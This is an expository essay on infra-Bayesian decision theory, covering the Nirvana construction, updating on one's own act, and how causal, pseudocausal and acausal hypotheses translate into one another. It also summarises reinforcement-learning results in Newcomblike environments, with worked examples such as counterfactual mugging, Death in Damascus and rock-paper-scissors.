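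In Newcomb's problem, the infra-Bayesian agent makes the same choice as an EDT agent that rules out mistaken predictions. The two disagree in counterfactual mugging, where the agent gets $10,000 on heads only if the predictor expects it to pay $100 on tails. Once the coin has come up tails, the EDT agent compares losing $100 with losing nothing and refuses to pay. The infra-Bayesian agent compares policies. Paying is worth $4,950 if the predictor has forecast it. If the predictor has forecast a refusal, an agent that pays has an even chance of reaching Nirvana, which makes the expected value infinite. Refusing is worth nothing if the predictor has forecast it and has infinite expected value otherwise. The worst case is $4,950 for paying and $0 for refusing, so the agent pays.

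The traveller in Damascus also gets a definite answer. If she stays, the worst case is that Death foresaw it, and she gets 0. If she rides to Aleppo, the worst case is that Death foresaw that, and she gets −1 because she also paid for the ride. So she stays. Her reasoning doesn't keep switching between the two cities, because she never holds Death's location fixed while imagining that she goes elsewhere, except in cases that she counts as Nirvana.

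The traveller can't escape by choosing at random, because Kosoy and Appel consider only deterministic policies. An agent that chose at random would have some chance of defying any definite forecast, and because Nirvana is infinitely valuable, every such policy would look infinitely good. An agent that wants to randomise has to use a device in its environment, such as the merchant's coin, and its hypotheses have to specify how far it can trust the device. If the traveller's hypothesis gives the coin an even chance of saving her whatever Death has foreseen, buying the toss is worth 5 minus the fee, so she buys it. If her hypothesis leaves open how the coin will land, the worst case is that it sends her to Death, so she doesn't buy the toss.

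### Updating on one's own act

In this construction, the modeller adds Nirvana by hand. Appel later found that Nirvana arises automatically if the agent starts with beliefs about the whole world, including its own behaviour, and then updates on the supposition that it acts in a certain way.

Ordinary updating has two steps. To update on an event, a Bayesian discards the probability of everything outside the event, then scales up what is left until it sums to 1. Scaling up causes trouble for a set of distributions, because each would need a different factor, and the factors contain information about which distributions expected the event. The infra-Bayesian rule leaves out the scaling and assigns a value to the outcomes outside the event. If U is the payoff, L the event and g the value the agent gives to outcomes outside it, the updated value is the minimum, over the distributions P in the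 set, of

(sum of P × U over outcomes in L) + (sum of P × g over outcomes outside L).

The choice of g depends on what the agent is updating on. When the agent observes something, such as the coin landing tails, g is what it would receive in the cases it has ruled out. So an agent that has seen tails in counterfactual mugging still counts the $10,000 it would have received on heads, and it pays, as it would have planned to before the toss.

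When the agent updates on its own act, g is the highest possible value. If payoffs run from 0 to 1, the value of an act a is the minimum over P of

P(a) × E(U | a) + (1 − P(a)) × 1,

where the first term is zero if P(a) is zero. Whatever probability the distribution gave to the agent's doing something else, the agent collects as though it were a guaranteed payoff.

Setting g = 0 instead would give the least relevant distributions the most influence. Suppose one distribution gives the act a probability of 0.2, another gives it 0.8, and the act yields 0.5 under both. With g = 0 their values are 0.1 and 0.4, so the worst case comes from the distribution that gives the act a low probability. With g = 1 their values are 0.9 and 0.6, so the worst case comes from the distribution that gives the act a high probability, which seems the right one for judging what the act would lead to.

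The rule doesn't divide by P(a), so it gives a value even to an act the agent is certain it won't do. That value is 1, the highest possible, so the agent does the act unless another is just as good. This is diagonalisation, and it follows from the update without a separate instruction such as the chicken rule. Appel claims that modal decision theory, whose agents look for proofs that an act leads to the best outcome, is a special case of the infra-Bayesian framework. If an agent of either kind has ruled out an act, it treats that act as leading to the best outcome.

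But the infra-Bayesian agent defies itself much more readily. A modal agent does so only if an act is provably ruled out, and an agent that explores does so only occasionally. Suppose an infra-Bayesian agent has one distribution and two acts that would both yield u, which is less than 1. If it thinks it will do the first with probability p, the first is worth 1 − p(1 − u), and the second is worth 1 − (1 − p)(1 − u). The first is worth more whenever p is below a half, so the agent does whichever act it thinks less likely, which is Bob's rule.

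### The cosmic ray problem

The cosmic ray problem, which critics use against EDT, shows both how defying a forecast can help an agent and how it can go wrong. An agent can go left, which is worth 0.4, or right, which is worth 0.5. A cosmic ray has a small chance of hitting its hardware, reversing its choice and damaging it so badly that it gets 0. The agent is 99.9 per cent sure that it will go left, and thinks that if it does go right, a cosmic ray will almost certainly be the reason. Under EDT, going right therefore has an expected value of about 0, and going left has an expected value of 0.4. The agent always goes left, so its forecast is correct and it gets the worse option.

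Appel works through three ways for an infra-Bayesian agent to model the situation.

| Distributions in the set | Left | Right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One: 99.9% left with no ray, 0.1% right with a ray | 0.4006 | 0.999 | right |
| Two: certainly left with no ray; certainly right with a ray | 0.4 | 0 | left |
| Two: 99.9% left with no ray and 0.1% right with a ray; 99.9% right with no ray and 0.1% left with a ray | 0.4006 | 0.5005 | right |

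The first model contains a single forecast of what the agent will do. Going left is worth 0.999 × 0.4 plus the 0.001 that the agent collects for not having gone right. Going right is worth 0.001 × 0 plus 0.999. The agent takes the better path, but for a poor reason. It would have gone right even if the path led over a cliff, because its model assigns zero probability to going right without a ray, which leaves the 0.5 out of the calculation.

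In the second model the agent can go either way, but a cosmic ray always accompanies going right. Going left is worth 0.4 on the distribution where the agent goes left and 1 on the distribution where it goes right, so its worst case is 0.4. Going right is worth 1 on the first distribution and 0 on the second, so its worst case is 0. If going right really caused a cosmic ray, the agent should go left.

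In the third model, the agent decides which way it means to go, and a ray reverses one decision in a thousand, whichever way the agent chose. The first of the model's two distributions is the only one in the first model. The second adds the case where the agent means to go right. That case is worth 0.999 × 0.5 + 0.001 = 0.5005 and is now the worst case for going right. The agent goes right because 0.5 is more than 0.4.

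Appel concludes that this dissolves the problem, since each model leads to a sensible choice in the situation it describes. That seems to answer the charge that the agent will be trapped by its own forecast, but it doesn't settle which model the agent should use. The second and third models differ on whether going right causes the ray or is only occasionally caused by one. Critics accuse EDT of missing this distinction. An infra-Bayesian agent avoids EDT's mistake if its set of distributions already reflects the difference.

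### Leaving one's own act open

The problem with the first model is its single probability for the agent's own act. Under such a model, an agent that was almost certain it wouldn't launch nuclear weapons would have a strong reason to launch them. Appel advises including a separate distribution for each thing the agent might do, without assigning probabilities to which distribution is right. The agent then defies a forecast only if every distribution in the set gives the act a low probability. A single distribution in which the agent launches the weapons and everyone dies is enough to give launching a value of 0.

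The distribution that determines an act's value needn't be the one that gives the act the highest probability. Suppose that under one distribution the agent is certain to perform the act and gets 0.8, while under another it has a 30 per cent chance of performing the act and would get only 0.1 if it did. The first distribution's value is 0.8. The second's is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.73, because the agent counts the 70 per cent chance of not performing the act as the best outcome, worth 1. The agent uses the lower value, 0.73.

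The same advice applies to whole policies, where using a single distribution is even more harmful because there are so many policies. Suppose an agent gives one policy a probability of 1 in 1,000 and expects 0.9 from it, and gives another a probability of 1 in 20,000 and expects 0.1. The first is worth 0.9999 and the second 0.999955. The agent would choose the second policy, which it expects to be terrible, because it thought it was so unlikely to have that policy.

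Even a careful agent may have some hypotheses that leave its choice open and others that don't. Suppose it gives a probability of 10 per cent to a hypothesis on which it certainly won't launch the weapons, and 90 per cent to hypotheses that include a distribution on which it does launch them and gets 0. Because launching would defy the first hypothesis, that hypothesis contributes 0.1 × 1 to the value of launching, and the rest contribute nothing. Launching is therefore worth 0.1, which is less than any tolerable alternative. The hypothesis that rules out launching affects the decision only in proportion to its probability.

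Appel also gives a reason why probability is the wrong tool here. Infra-Bayesians use sets of distributions for things the agent can't predict, such as an opponent with more computing power. An agent that defies its own forecasts is similarly unpredictable to itself, because it can check the forecast of its next act, calculate a little further, and then act to make the forecast wrong. Levi and Spohn also deny a deliberating agent a probability for its present act, but they think the agent would have no use for one, whereas Appel's agent would use it to prove itself wrong.

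Bob's researchers could try to persuade such an agent that the word on their screen is always true. Under this hypothesis, either the screen shows "left" and the agent presses left, or it shows "right" and the agent presses right. A policy of pressing the other button contradicts both cases, so it has the highest possible value under the hypothesis. Unless the agent has a strong reason to do otherwise, it presses the other button and refutes the hypothesis. Appel regards this as healthy because it shows that the agent had a choice, contrary to the hypothesis.

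### Where the value of Nirvana comes from

One complaint is that Kosoy and Appel got the answers they wanted by stipulating a prize. Kosoy agrees on AXRP that Nirvana began as an ad hoc device, but says it later turned out to follow from the treatment of impossible events. A hypothesis can forbid an event by allowing no probability distributions over what would come after it. The agent values a set of distributions by its worst member, so removing members can raise the value but never lower it, and the empty set must be valued at least as highly as any other. Mathematicians accordingly define the minimum of an empty set as infinity, or as 1 if the scale stops at 1. "The agent goes to Nirvana if it departs from the forecast" then means only that, according to this hypothesis, the agent can't depart from the forecast.

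This answers the objection that the prize is arbitrary, if one accepts that the agent should judge a hypothesis by its worst case. A critic who rejects this premise will find the high value of impossible events just as strange.

One reader asked why the agent shouldn't do the reverse, and plan for the best case while treating a falsified forecast as infinitely bad. In Newcomb's problem, the best case for one-boxing would be $1,000,000 and the best case for two-boxing $1,000, since an agent hoping for the best would never expect to falsify a forecast. Kosoy and Appel agree that this gives the same choice. (It is important to reverse both parts. An agent that planned for the worst and dreaded falsifying a forecast would see infinite loss in every option and have no reason to prefer any of them.)

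Kosoy's reason for keeping the worst-case rule is unrelated to predictors. If the agent can learn which of its hypotheses hold, then in the long run it will get at least as much as any true hypothesis guarantees, whatever happens in the parts of the world that hypothesis leaves open. Planning for the best case gives no such guarantee. For example, suppose an agent knows only that every second digit of a sequence is 0, and someone sells a $1 ticket that pays $2 if the next of the other digits is 1. An agent that plans for the best case will buy the ticket, and will keep buying tickets even if those other digits are always 0. This is a good defence of the worst-case rule, but it doesn't rest on Newcomb's problem. The agent solves that problem because falsified forecasts are ranked at the opposite end of the scale from the cases it plans for.

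### How good Nirvana has to be

An infinitely valuable Nirvana can outweigh everything else in a decision. If a hypothesis with a probability of one in a million predicts that the agent won't do something, then doing it has infinite expected value, regardless of the other hypotheses. Infinite value also makes the best of the three models of the cosmic ray unusable. Both distributions in that model assign some probability to each act, so whichever act the agent considers, there is some chance under both that it does the other. If Nirvana is worth infinity instead of 1, left and right are both infinitely good, and the agent can't compare them. Appel calls the infinite version of the update spectacularly aggressive and doesn't recommend it.

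If the highest possible value is 1, the hypothesis with a probability of one in a million can add at most a millionth to the value of an act. But a finite Nirvana may be too small for the agent to disregard mistaken forecasts. Suppose Nirvana is worth N dollars in counterfactual mugging. An agent that pays when the predictor expected a refusal gets nothing on heads and N on tails, an average of N/2. If the predictor is right, paying is worth $4,950 on average. The agent can therefore disregard the mistaken forecast only if N is at least $9,900. The best ordinary payoff, $10,000, is just large enough to serve as N.

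If the coin lands tails only one time in ten, paying is worth $8,990 when the predictor is right but only $1,000 when it wrongly expects a refusal, because the agent seldom gets the chance to prove it wrong. The mistaken forecast is now the worst case, so the agent would give up the whole game for a sure $2,000. A larger N would correct this but would make the agent more eager to defy forecasts everywhere else.

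No value N assigned to a defied forecast helps an agent that never gets the chance to defy it. In the transparent Newcomb problem, a predictor leaves the box empty if it wrongly expects the agent to take both boxes on seeing the million. The agent then never sees the million, so it can't prove the predictor wrong by leaving the $1,000 behind.

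## How acausal, pseudocausal and causal hypotheses translate into one another

The Nirvana construction fails in the transparent Newcomb problem because the agent may never get to prove a mistaken forecast wrong. In 2020 Kosoy and Appel divided hypotheses into causal, pseudocausal and acausal ones, partly to distinguish the problems where this happens. Their definitions were long, and in 2021 Appel found simpler ones based on what a complete state of the world has to record.

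### What a state records

A hypothesis is causal if its states are environments. An environment here is a fixed rule that gives the next observation after any possible history of actions and observations. To find what a policy leads to, we let it act in the environment and record the resulting history.

A hypothesis is pseudocausal if its states are just histories. To find what a policy leads to, we keep the histories in which the policy would have taken every action. The other histories contradict the policy, so the agent values them as it values Nirvana.

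A hypothesis is acausal if each state is a history labelled with the policy that produced it. We then keep only the states labelled with the policy we are asking about.

The transparent Newcomb problem with a predictor that never errs shows why the label matters. An agent with the "leaving" policy leaves the $1,000 if it sees the million, and takes both boxes if the million is missing. An agent with the "taking" policy takes both boxes in either case. Only the taking policy produces the history in which the million is missing and the agent takes both boxes, and an acausal hypothesis can record this in the label. Without the label, that history also fits the leaving policy, which takes both boxes when the million is missing. So a pseudocausal hypothesis can't rule out that an agent with the leaving policy will find the million missing.

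Every causal hypothesis is also pseudocausal, and the acausal class contains every belief function. Some famous problems need only a causal hypothesis. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* notes that the opaque Newcomb problem with a perfect predictor is equivalent to an ordinary environment in which taking one box yields the million and taking both yields $1,000. The agent acts before it sees anything, so its history would be the same if, instead of a predictor, a machine filled the box at the moment of choice.

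Appel also describes the classes as processes that unfold one step at a time. If every action has a definite result in every state, the process gives a causal hypothesis. If some actions lead to a contradiction, it gives a pseudocausal one. The rest of the acausal class requires the agent to update the starting state on its whole policy before it acts. This fits the idea that the policy is a mathematical fact, which was true before the agent acted and could have been worked out by a predictor.

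### The pseudocausality condition

Let Θ(π) be the set of distributions over histories that a hypothesis allows if the predictor correctly expects policy π. If the predictor expects π but the agent's policy is π′, events go as they would have gone for π until the agent does something that π would not have done. That action contradicts the prediction, and the contradiction counts as Nirvana.

If payoffs U run from 0 to 1 and Nirvana is worth 1, the value to the agent of having π′ when the predictor expects π is the minimum, over the distributions P in Θ(π), of

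(sum of P(h) × U(h) over the histories h that π′ could produce) + (probability under P of all other histories).

Call this V(π′ | π). When the forecast is correct, the value is V(π′ | π′), which is just the lowest expected payoff in Θ(π′). The hypothesis is pseudocausal if

V(π′ | π) ≥ V(π′ | π′)

for all policies π and π′ and all payoff functions U. In other words, once we count the agent's chance of refuting a mistaken forecast, being mispredicted is never worse for it than being predicted correctly. Appel describes this as a fairness condition on predictors. They may get the agent wrong, but they have to leave themselves open to refutation.

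In the opaque Newcomb problem, the agent refutes a mistaken forecast as soon as it acts, so the left side is 1 and the condition holds. In the transparent problem with a perfect predictor, if the predictor mistakes an agent with the leaving policy for a taker, the agent gets $1,000 and does nothing to refute the forecast. The agent would have got $1,000,000 if the predictor had been right, so the condition fails.

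The 2020 definition gave Nirvana infinite value. This makes the condition much easier to meet, because any chance of refuting a mistaken forecast is enough. The condition then excludes only hypotheses in which what happens to the agent depends on what it would do in situations that have no chance of arising. Appel now finds the 2020 treatment somewhat embarrassing and attributes much of its complexity to combining an infinite Nirvana with payoffs between 0 and 1. The 2021 treatment allows either value for Nirvana but uses a different scale of payoffs for each.

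### From pseudocausal to causal

We can think of a history in a pseudocausal hypothesis as a script. If the agent takes the next action in the script, the next observation in the script appears. If it does anything else, there is a contradiction and the process stops.

Appel turns this into a causal hypothesis by having the process move permanently to a new state called Nirvana instead of stopping. Any history that reaches Nirvana is worth 1, or infinity on the other scale. Every action now has a definite result, so each script has become an environment.

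In counterfactual mugging, for example, one script for an agent expected to refuse is "the coin lands tails, the agent refuses to pay, and it loses nothing". The corresponding environment shows tails, takes nothing if the agent refuses, and sends the agent to Nirvana if it pays.

Appel proves that the new hypothesis is causal and that every policy has the same value as before. The new hypothesis also allows the agent to reach Nirvana at any moment for no reason, but this is never the worst case, so it doesn't affect the values. The translation loses nothing because it only adds a state to represent the contradiction.

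*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* lets the probabilities of the possible histories sum to less than 1 instead of using the extra state. It treats the missing probability as the chance of a contradiction. It measures losses instead of payoffs, so the missing probability adds no loss, and a contradiction is again the best possible outcome.

The environments are now causal, but an agent that followed CDT in them could still go wrong. Take the two environments for Newcomb's problem, one with a one-boxing forecast written into it and one with a two-boxing forecast, and let Nirvana be worth $1,001,000. A follower of CDT would give the first environment some probability q. One-boxing would then be worth

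q × $1,000,000 + (1 − q) × $1,001,000,

and two-boxing would be worth

q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000.

Two-boxing has the higher expected value once q exceeds about 99.9 per cent. An agent sure enough of being a one-boxer would therefore take both boxes, hoping to reach Nirvana by defying the forecast. The infra-Bayesian agent avoids this because it assigns no probabilities to the two environments and plans for the worse one. The translation thus moves the dependence on policy from the environments to the worst-case rule, which matches the forecast to whatever policy the agent is considering.

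### Why a Bayesian needs only two classes

The pseudocausal class is of interest only because infra-Bayesian hypotheses can be sets. Suppose that a hypothesis gives a single distribution for each policy, that Nirvana is worth 1, and that some history h, which both π and π′ could produce, is more probable when the predictor expects π than when it expects π′. Let the payoff be 0 for h and 1 for everything else. An agent with policy π′ then has an expected payoff of 1 minus the probability of h, so it does worse when the predictor expects π, which violates the pseudocausality condition.

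The same argument works with π and π′ exchanged, so h must be equally probable under both. A history's probability therefore can't depend on the agent's policy, except that it is zero if the policy would never produce that history. This is also true of ordinary environments, because the chance of each observation depends only on what the agent has seen and done. So the pseudocausal hypotheses are the same as the causal ones. Appel says more briefly, in reply to a reader, that every ordinary environment is already causal.

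This argument doesn't apply to a set of distributions that includes mistaken forecasts alongside the correct one. In counterfactual mugging, the set for an agent that pays can contain one distribution in which the predictor expected payment and another in which it expected a refusal. The history "heads, and the agent gets nothing" has a probability of zero in the first distribution and one half in the second. The hypothesis doesn't have to assign a probability to the mistake.

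The argument is also valid only if Nirvana is worth no more than the best payoff. If Nirvana is infinitely valuable, a hypothesis with one distribution per policy can be pseudocausal without being causal, as in counterfactual mugging with only correct forecasts.

### What an acausal hypothesis can lose

We turn an acausal hypothesis into a pseudocausal one by deleting the policy labels and keeping the histories. Appel proves that the result is always pseudocausal. But the agent now has to allow that the predictor may have mistaken its policy for any other, so the new value of π′ is the lowest V(π′ | π) over all π. Because the correct forecast is still among the possibilities, no policy can gain value, and a policy loses value if some mistake would be worse for it than a correct forecast.

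In the transparent problem with a perfect predictor, the value of the leaving policy falls from $1,000,000 to $1,000, while the taking policy is still worth $1,000. If the predictor wrongly predicts that a taking agent will leave the $1,000, it fills the box, and the agent refutes the prediction by taking both. The two policies therefore tie, and the agent no longer has a reason to prefer the leaving policy.

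In Appel's example of a less complete failure, an agent dies and comes before Anubis, the Egyptian god who judges the dead. If Anubis approves, the agent goes to the afterlife. Otherwise, a monster called Ammit devours it. Anubis bases his verdict entirely on what the agent would do in a test situation that is very unlikely to arise.

Suppose the test has a 1 per cent chance of arising, whatever the verdict. The afterlife is worth 1, being devoured is worth 0, and Nirvana is worth 1. An agent that would behave well in the test gets 1 if Anubis predicts it correctly. If Anubis expects it to behave badly, it gets

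0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01.

The mistake costs the agent nearly everything, and the chance to refute it gives back only 0.01. (If the test could arise only in the afterlife, a condemned agent would have no chance at all, as in the transparent problem.)

There are two ways to prevent the loss. Anubis could give the test less weight, so that a mistake about it has only a small effect on the verdict. Or the agent could value the afterlife less relative to Nirvana. If the afterlife were worth only 0.01, the agent would get 0.01 whether or not Anubis was right. Raising Nirvana to 100 and leaving the afterlife at 1 would have the same effect.

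Appel combines both remedies in a weaker condition called x-pseudocausality, where x is a number above 0 and at most 1. The condition uses the total variation distance between two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical, and 1 if they have no outcomes in common. For hypotheses that consist of sets of distributions, the condition is that for every π and π′, and every P in Θ(π),

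(probability under P of histories that π′ could not produce) ≥ x × (distance from P to the nearest member of Θ(π′)).

The left side is the agent's chance of refuting the forecast, and the distance on the right measures how much difference the mistake makes. Setting x to 1 gives the original condition. Appel proves that if a hypothesis is x-pseudocausal and no payoff exceeds x, deleting the labels does not change the value of any policy.

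With the original Anubis, the chance of refutation is 0.01 and the distance is 1, because his mistake reverses the verdict. So x can be at most 0.01. Suppose instead that a mistake about the test only raises the chance of being devoured from 0 to 1 per cent. The distance is then 0.01 for the histories in which the test arises, plus 1 per cent of the remaining 0.99, or 0.0199 in all. Now x can be as high as 0.01 / 0.0199, which is about a half. If the afterlife is worth 0.5, a correct forecast gives the agent 0.5, and a mistaken one gives it

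0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.50005,

so it loses nothing.

Raising the value of Nirvana lets more problems take a pseudocausal form, and then a causal one, but it also makes the agent more inclined to defy predictions of itself.

### Sorting the problems

We can use this condition to sort the problems discussed so far, including XOR blackmail. In that problem, the honest predictor sends its letter only if either the house is sound and the agent will pay, or the house has termites and the agent won't pay. Suppose the chance of termites is 1 per cent.

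In the table, the predictor's forecasts are perfect unless otherwise noted. The last column gives the largest x for which each problem is x-pseudocausal.

| Problem | Mistake that is hardest to refute | Chance of refuting it | Largest x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque Newcomb | either one | 1 | 1 |
| Death in Damascus | either one | 1 | 1 |
| Counterfactual mugging | either one | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| XOR blackmail | taking a payer for a refuser | 1/100 | 1/100 |
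| Transparent Newcomb, 1 error in 100 | taking a leaver for a taker | 1/100 | 1/99 |
| Transparent Newcomb, no errors | taking a leaver for a taker | 0 | none |

If Nirvana is infinitely valuable, any chance above zero of reaching it is enough, so every problem except the last is pseudocausal. This agrees with Kosoy and Appel's 2020 list. In a later comment, Appel says that counterfactual mugging and XOR blackmail are pseudocausal and that transparent Newcomb needs the acausal class. This is also right if "transparent Newcomb" means the version with a perfect predictor.

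If Nirvana is worth only as much as the best payoff, only the first two problems meet the full condition without changes. But the condition covers every possible payoff function, and a weaker one may be enough for the actual payoffs. In XOR blackmail, no mistake by the predictor hurts the agent. If it mistakes a refuser for a payer, it will usually send a letter to a house without termites, and the agent refutes the prediction by refusing. If it mistakes a payer for a refuser, the agent usually gets no letter and keeps its $1,000. So the translation preserves the values without any extra reward from Nirvana, and *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* finds that the agent should refuse. Refusing costs $10,000 on average, all of it from termites, while paying costs $10,990.

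The transparent problem with occasional errors requires a much higher value for Nirvana. If the predictor errs 1% of the time, the leaving policy is worth $990,010 with a correct forecast. If the predictor mistakes the agent for a taker, the policy is worth $990 plus a hundredth of the value of Nirvana. Nirvana would have to be worth about $98.9 million before the agent could disregard that mistake.

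Kosoy and Appel explain that a perfect predictor causes trouble when a wrong forecast would keep the agent out of the only situation where it could refute that forecast. This happens when the agent accepts a loss in a good situation so that the situation will arise, because a wrong forecast stops it from arising. If the agent instead accepts a loss in a bad situation so that the situation won't arise, a wrong forecast makes it arise, and the agent can refute the forecast there. By this test, Parfit's hitchhiker also needs the acausal class if the driver is never wrong. A driver who wrongly expected the hitchhiker not to pay would leave her in the desert, where she can't show that she would have paid.

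A variant of the transparent problem illustrates the difference. In this variant, the predictor leaves the box empty if and only if it expects the agent to take both boxes on seeing it empty. The best policy is to take only the empty box if the million is missing and both boxes if it is there, which earns $1,001,000. If the predictor wrongly expects an agent with this policy to take both boxes on seeing an empty one, it leaves the box empty, and the agent proves it wrong by taking only that box.

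This variant still fails Appel's condition, even with an infinite Nirvana. If the predictor mistakes an agent that always takes both boxes for one with the best policy, the agent finds the million and takes both boxes without contradicting the prediction. Appel's condition covers every payoff function, including those on which finding the million is bad. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* uses a condition that tolerates mistakes that happen to benefit the agent. A problem is pseudocausal in this sense if it has an optimal policy π* such that every policy leading only to histories that π* could have produced is also optimal.

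Every problem in the table except the last meets this condition, including the variant. In the last problem, the taking policy leads only to "the box is empty, and the agent takes both". The leaving policy could also have produced that history, but the taking policy is far from optimal. This condition seems more useful for someone who only wants to know whether the agent will choose well. Appel's condition is better suited to translating a hypothesis without knowing what the agent will want.

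### Repeating the problem

A predictor that errs only rarely can still be hard to refute in a single round. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* considers a transparent problem in which the predictor always fills the box for a leaver, and by mistake sometimes fills it for a taker. Suppose it makes this mistake 1 per cent of the time and Nirvana is worth $1,001,000, the most that the boxes can hold. In the worst case the predictor expects a taker. The leaving policy is then worth

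0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000,

and so is the taking policy, since a taker that finds the million really does get $1,001,000. The agent has no reason to prefer either.

Over several rounds the tie breaks, because a contradiction in any round cancels the losses from all of them. If the predictor mistakes a leaver for a taker in both of two rounds, the chance that the leaver never refutes a prediction is 0.99 × 0.99, or 98.01 per cent. The leaving policy is then worth $20,900 a round in the worst case, while the taking policy is still worth $11,000. With 1,000 rounds, the worst case for a leaver is about a hundred wrong predictions, since more would make a refutation too likely. The leaving policy is then worth about $964,000 a round.

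The same reasoning gives a general theorem. If a repeated problem meets the essay's condition, the agent's worst-case loss approaches the lowest loss possible in the original problem as the agent becomes more patient. Each round with a harmful mistake has at least a fixed positive chance of ending in a refutation. A few such rounds make little difference to a patient agent's average, and many are very unlikely to pass without a refutation. The argument does not apply to the transparent problem with a perfect predictor, because the chance of refutation there is zero in every round.

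One critic took the failure on that problem as a sign that infra-Bayesians ask which actions look good across a set of possibilities, when they should ask what logically causes an agent's program to succeed. The reply was that an agent's beliefs must take a form that it could learn, and that it doesn't start with a system of logical relationships. This is a reasonable defence of the pseudocausal class for agents that have to learn, but it doesn't help an agent that already knows how the perfect predictor works and wants the million.

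### Restating the remaining problems

Kosoy and Appel suggested two ways to put even the perfect transparent problem into causal form. One is to make the agent's acts slightly random by having a coin occasionally reverse its intention. The predictor knows how the coin will land but may be wrong about the intention. Suppose it wrongly expects the agent to intend to take both boxes, and the coin is going to reverse the agent's intention. The predictor then expects the agent to leave the $1,000, so it fills the box. The agent sees the million and intends to leave the $1,000, which contradicts the forecast of its intention and sends it to Nirvana. The agent therefore has some chance of refuting any mistake that matters, but it sometimes has to act against its own intentions.

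The other way changes what counts as possible and keeps the agent's acts the same. Imagine a predictor whose error rate falls towards zero, from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent and so on. If Nirvana is infinitely valuable, a leaver that the predictor mistakes for a taker has infinite expected value at every step, because it always has some chance of seeing the million and so of reaching Nirvana. At an error rate of exactly zero, its value drops to $1,000. To prevent the drop, Kosoy and Appel let a hypothesis mark Nirvana as possible even when its probability is zero, and they treat this bare possibility as infinitely valuable too. The mistaken forecast is then no longer the worst case, and the leaving policy is worth $1,000,000 again.

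They prove that every acausal hypothesis translates into a causal one of this extended kind, and that removing Nirvana gives back the original hypothesis. So one can always restate acausal dependence in terms of environments that respond only to actions, if one lets an infinite reward influence the agent even when it has no chance of getting it. This doesn't work with a finite Nirvana, because a finite reward with probability zero adds nothing to the value of a policy.

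## What learning agents do when their environment predicts them

An agent can use these translations only if it already has a hypothesis in which something predicts it. An agent without one could instead try its options many times and repeat whichever brings the most reward. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies such agents, usually assumes that rewards depend only on the agent's situation and its acts. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens when rewards also depend directly on the agent's policy.

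One example is a driverless car that chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers can't tell which kind of day it is, so they treat the car the same on both, and the car learns that careful driving is better. But once many such cars are on the road and always drive carefully, people learn that they can cut in front of them. Journeys then take much longer than the experiment suggested, and some of the safety gain disappears.

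### Learning the value of each act

Bell and colleagues study agents that keep an estimate of how much each act pays and mostly take the act with the highest estimate. A policy here is a probability for each act. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box holds 10 or nothing and the other box holds 5. If the agent one-boxes with probability p, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability p. One-boxing is then worth 10p and two-boxing is worth 10p + 5, so the policy earns on average

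p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p.

The best policy is to always take one box, which earns 10. But at every value of p, the agent finds that taking both boxes earns 5 more, so it takes both more and more often, and its average earnings fall towards 5.

Bell and colleagues prove that, under two conditions, a learning agent can settle only on a ratifiable policy, meaning here one that takes only acts that are best when the environment has adapted to that policy. The conditions are that the agent comes ever closer to always choosing the act with the highest estimated value, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy settles. If some other act were better, the agent's estimates would eventually reflect that and its policy would change. Several standard learning rules meet the accuracy condition, provided that rewards vary continuously with the policy, the agent keeps trying every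 act, and it adjusts its estimates at a suitable rate.

If the agent stops trying some acts, it could settle on one-boxing after all, because its estimates then need to be accurate only for the acts it keeps taking. It would earn 10 every time without finding out that two-boxing would have earned 15.

The result also depends on the predictor forecasting the agent's policy and not its particular act. If the predictor also foresaw the agent's experiments, the agent would learn to one-box, and Garrabrant's agent would likewise learn to take the five. Bell and colleagues think forecasts of the policy are more realistic for AI, because a program can choose at least pseudo-randomly, while someone with its source code knows the probabilities.

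### Learners that never settle

If rewards vary continuously with the policy, at least one ratifiable policy exists, but the agent may be unable to reach it. When the traveller in Damascus can randomise and Death foresees only her probabilities, her only ratifiable policy, which is also her best, is to choose each city half the time. An agent that takes the best-looking act except for occasional experiments can't settle on this policy, because it always strongly favours one city.

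Such an agent might still go to each city on half of the days, but this doesn't help much, because Death knows which city the agent favours each day. If the agent experiments 1 per cent of the time, it survives only when either its choice or Death's guess, but not both, is the city it doesn't favour that day. The chance of this is 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 2 per cent. If the agent tossed a coin every day, it would survive half the time.

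Softmax agents take each act with a probability that rises smoothly with its estimated value. A temperature setting controls how random their choices are, and it falls as they learn. Bell and colleagues tested them on a variant in which meeting Death in Aleppo gives a reward of 5 instead of 0. If p is the probability of going to Aleppo, going there is worth 10 − 5p and staying is worth 10p. The two are equal when p is two-thirds, which is both the only ratifiable policy and the best one.

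They let the temperature fall as n^(−α), where n is the number of rounds so far and a larger α means faster cooling. They ran 20,000 trials of 5,000 rounds for most values of α, and 510,000 trials for each value they tested between 0.5 and 0.55. A trial counted as a success if the agent ended up valuing Aleppo at 5.5 or more, since an agent that always went there would get 5. The agents reliably succeeded if the temperature fell slowly enough. The success rate also bent sharply at α = 0.5, and this bend kept appearing when they repeated the experiment.

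Lowering a softmax agent's temperature slowly doesn't always make it settle on a policy. Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three acts in which the only ratifiable policy is to take each act with probability 1/3. Near that policy, the rewards push the agent's probabilities further apart. Bell and colleagues prove that a large class of agents, including softmax agents with falling temperatures, will almost surely never settle on a policy in this problem.

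Bell and colleagues also tried rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who plays each move with the same probability as the agent. The agent's reward is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. If the agent mostly plays rock, so does the opponent, and paper looks best. Once the agent mostly plays paper, scissors looks best, and so on. In five runs with each kind of agent, the agents kept changing their favourite move, and the ones that experimented 1 per cent of the time changed it less and less often. They suspect that neither kind of agent ever settles, but they haven't proved it.

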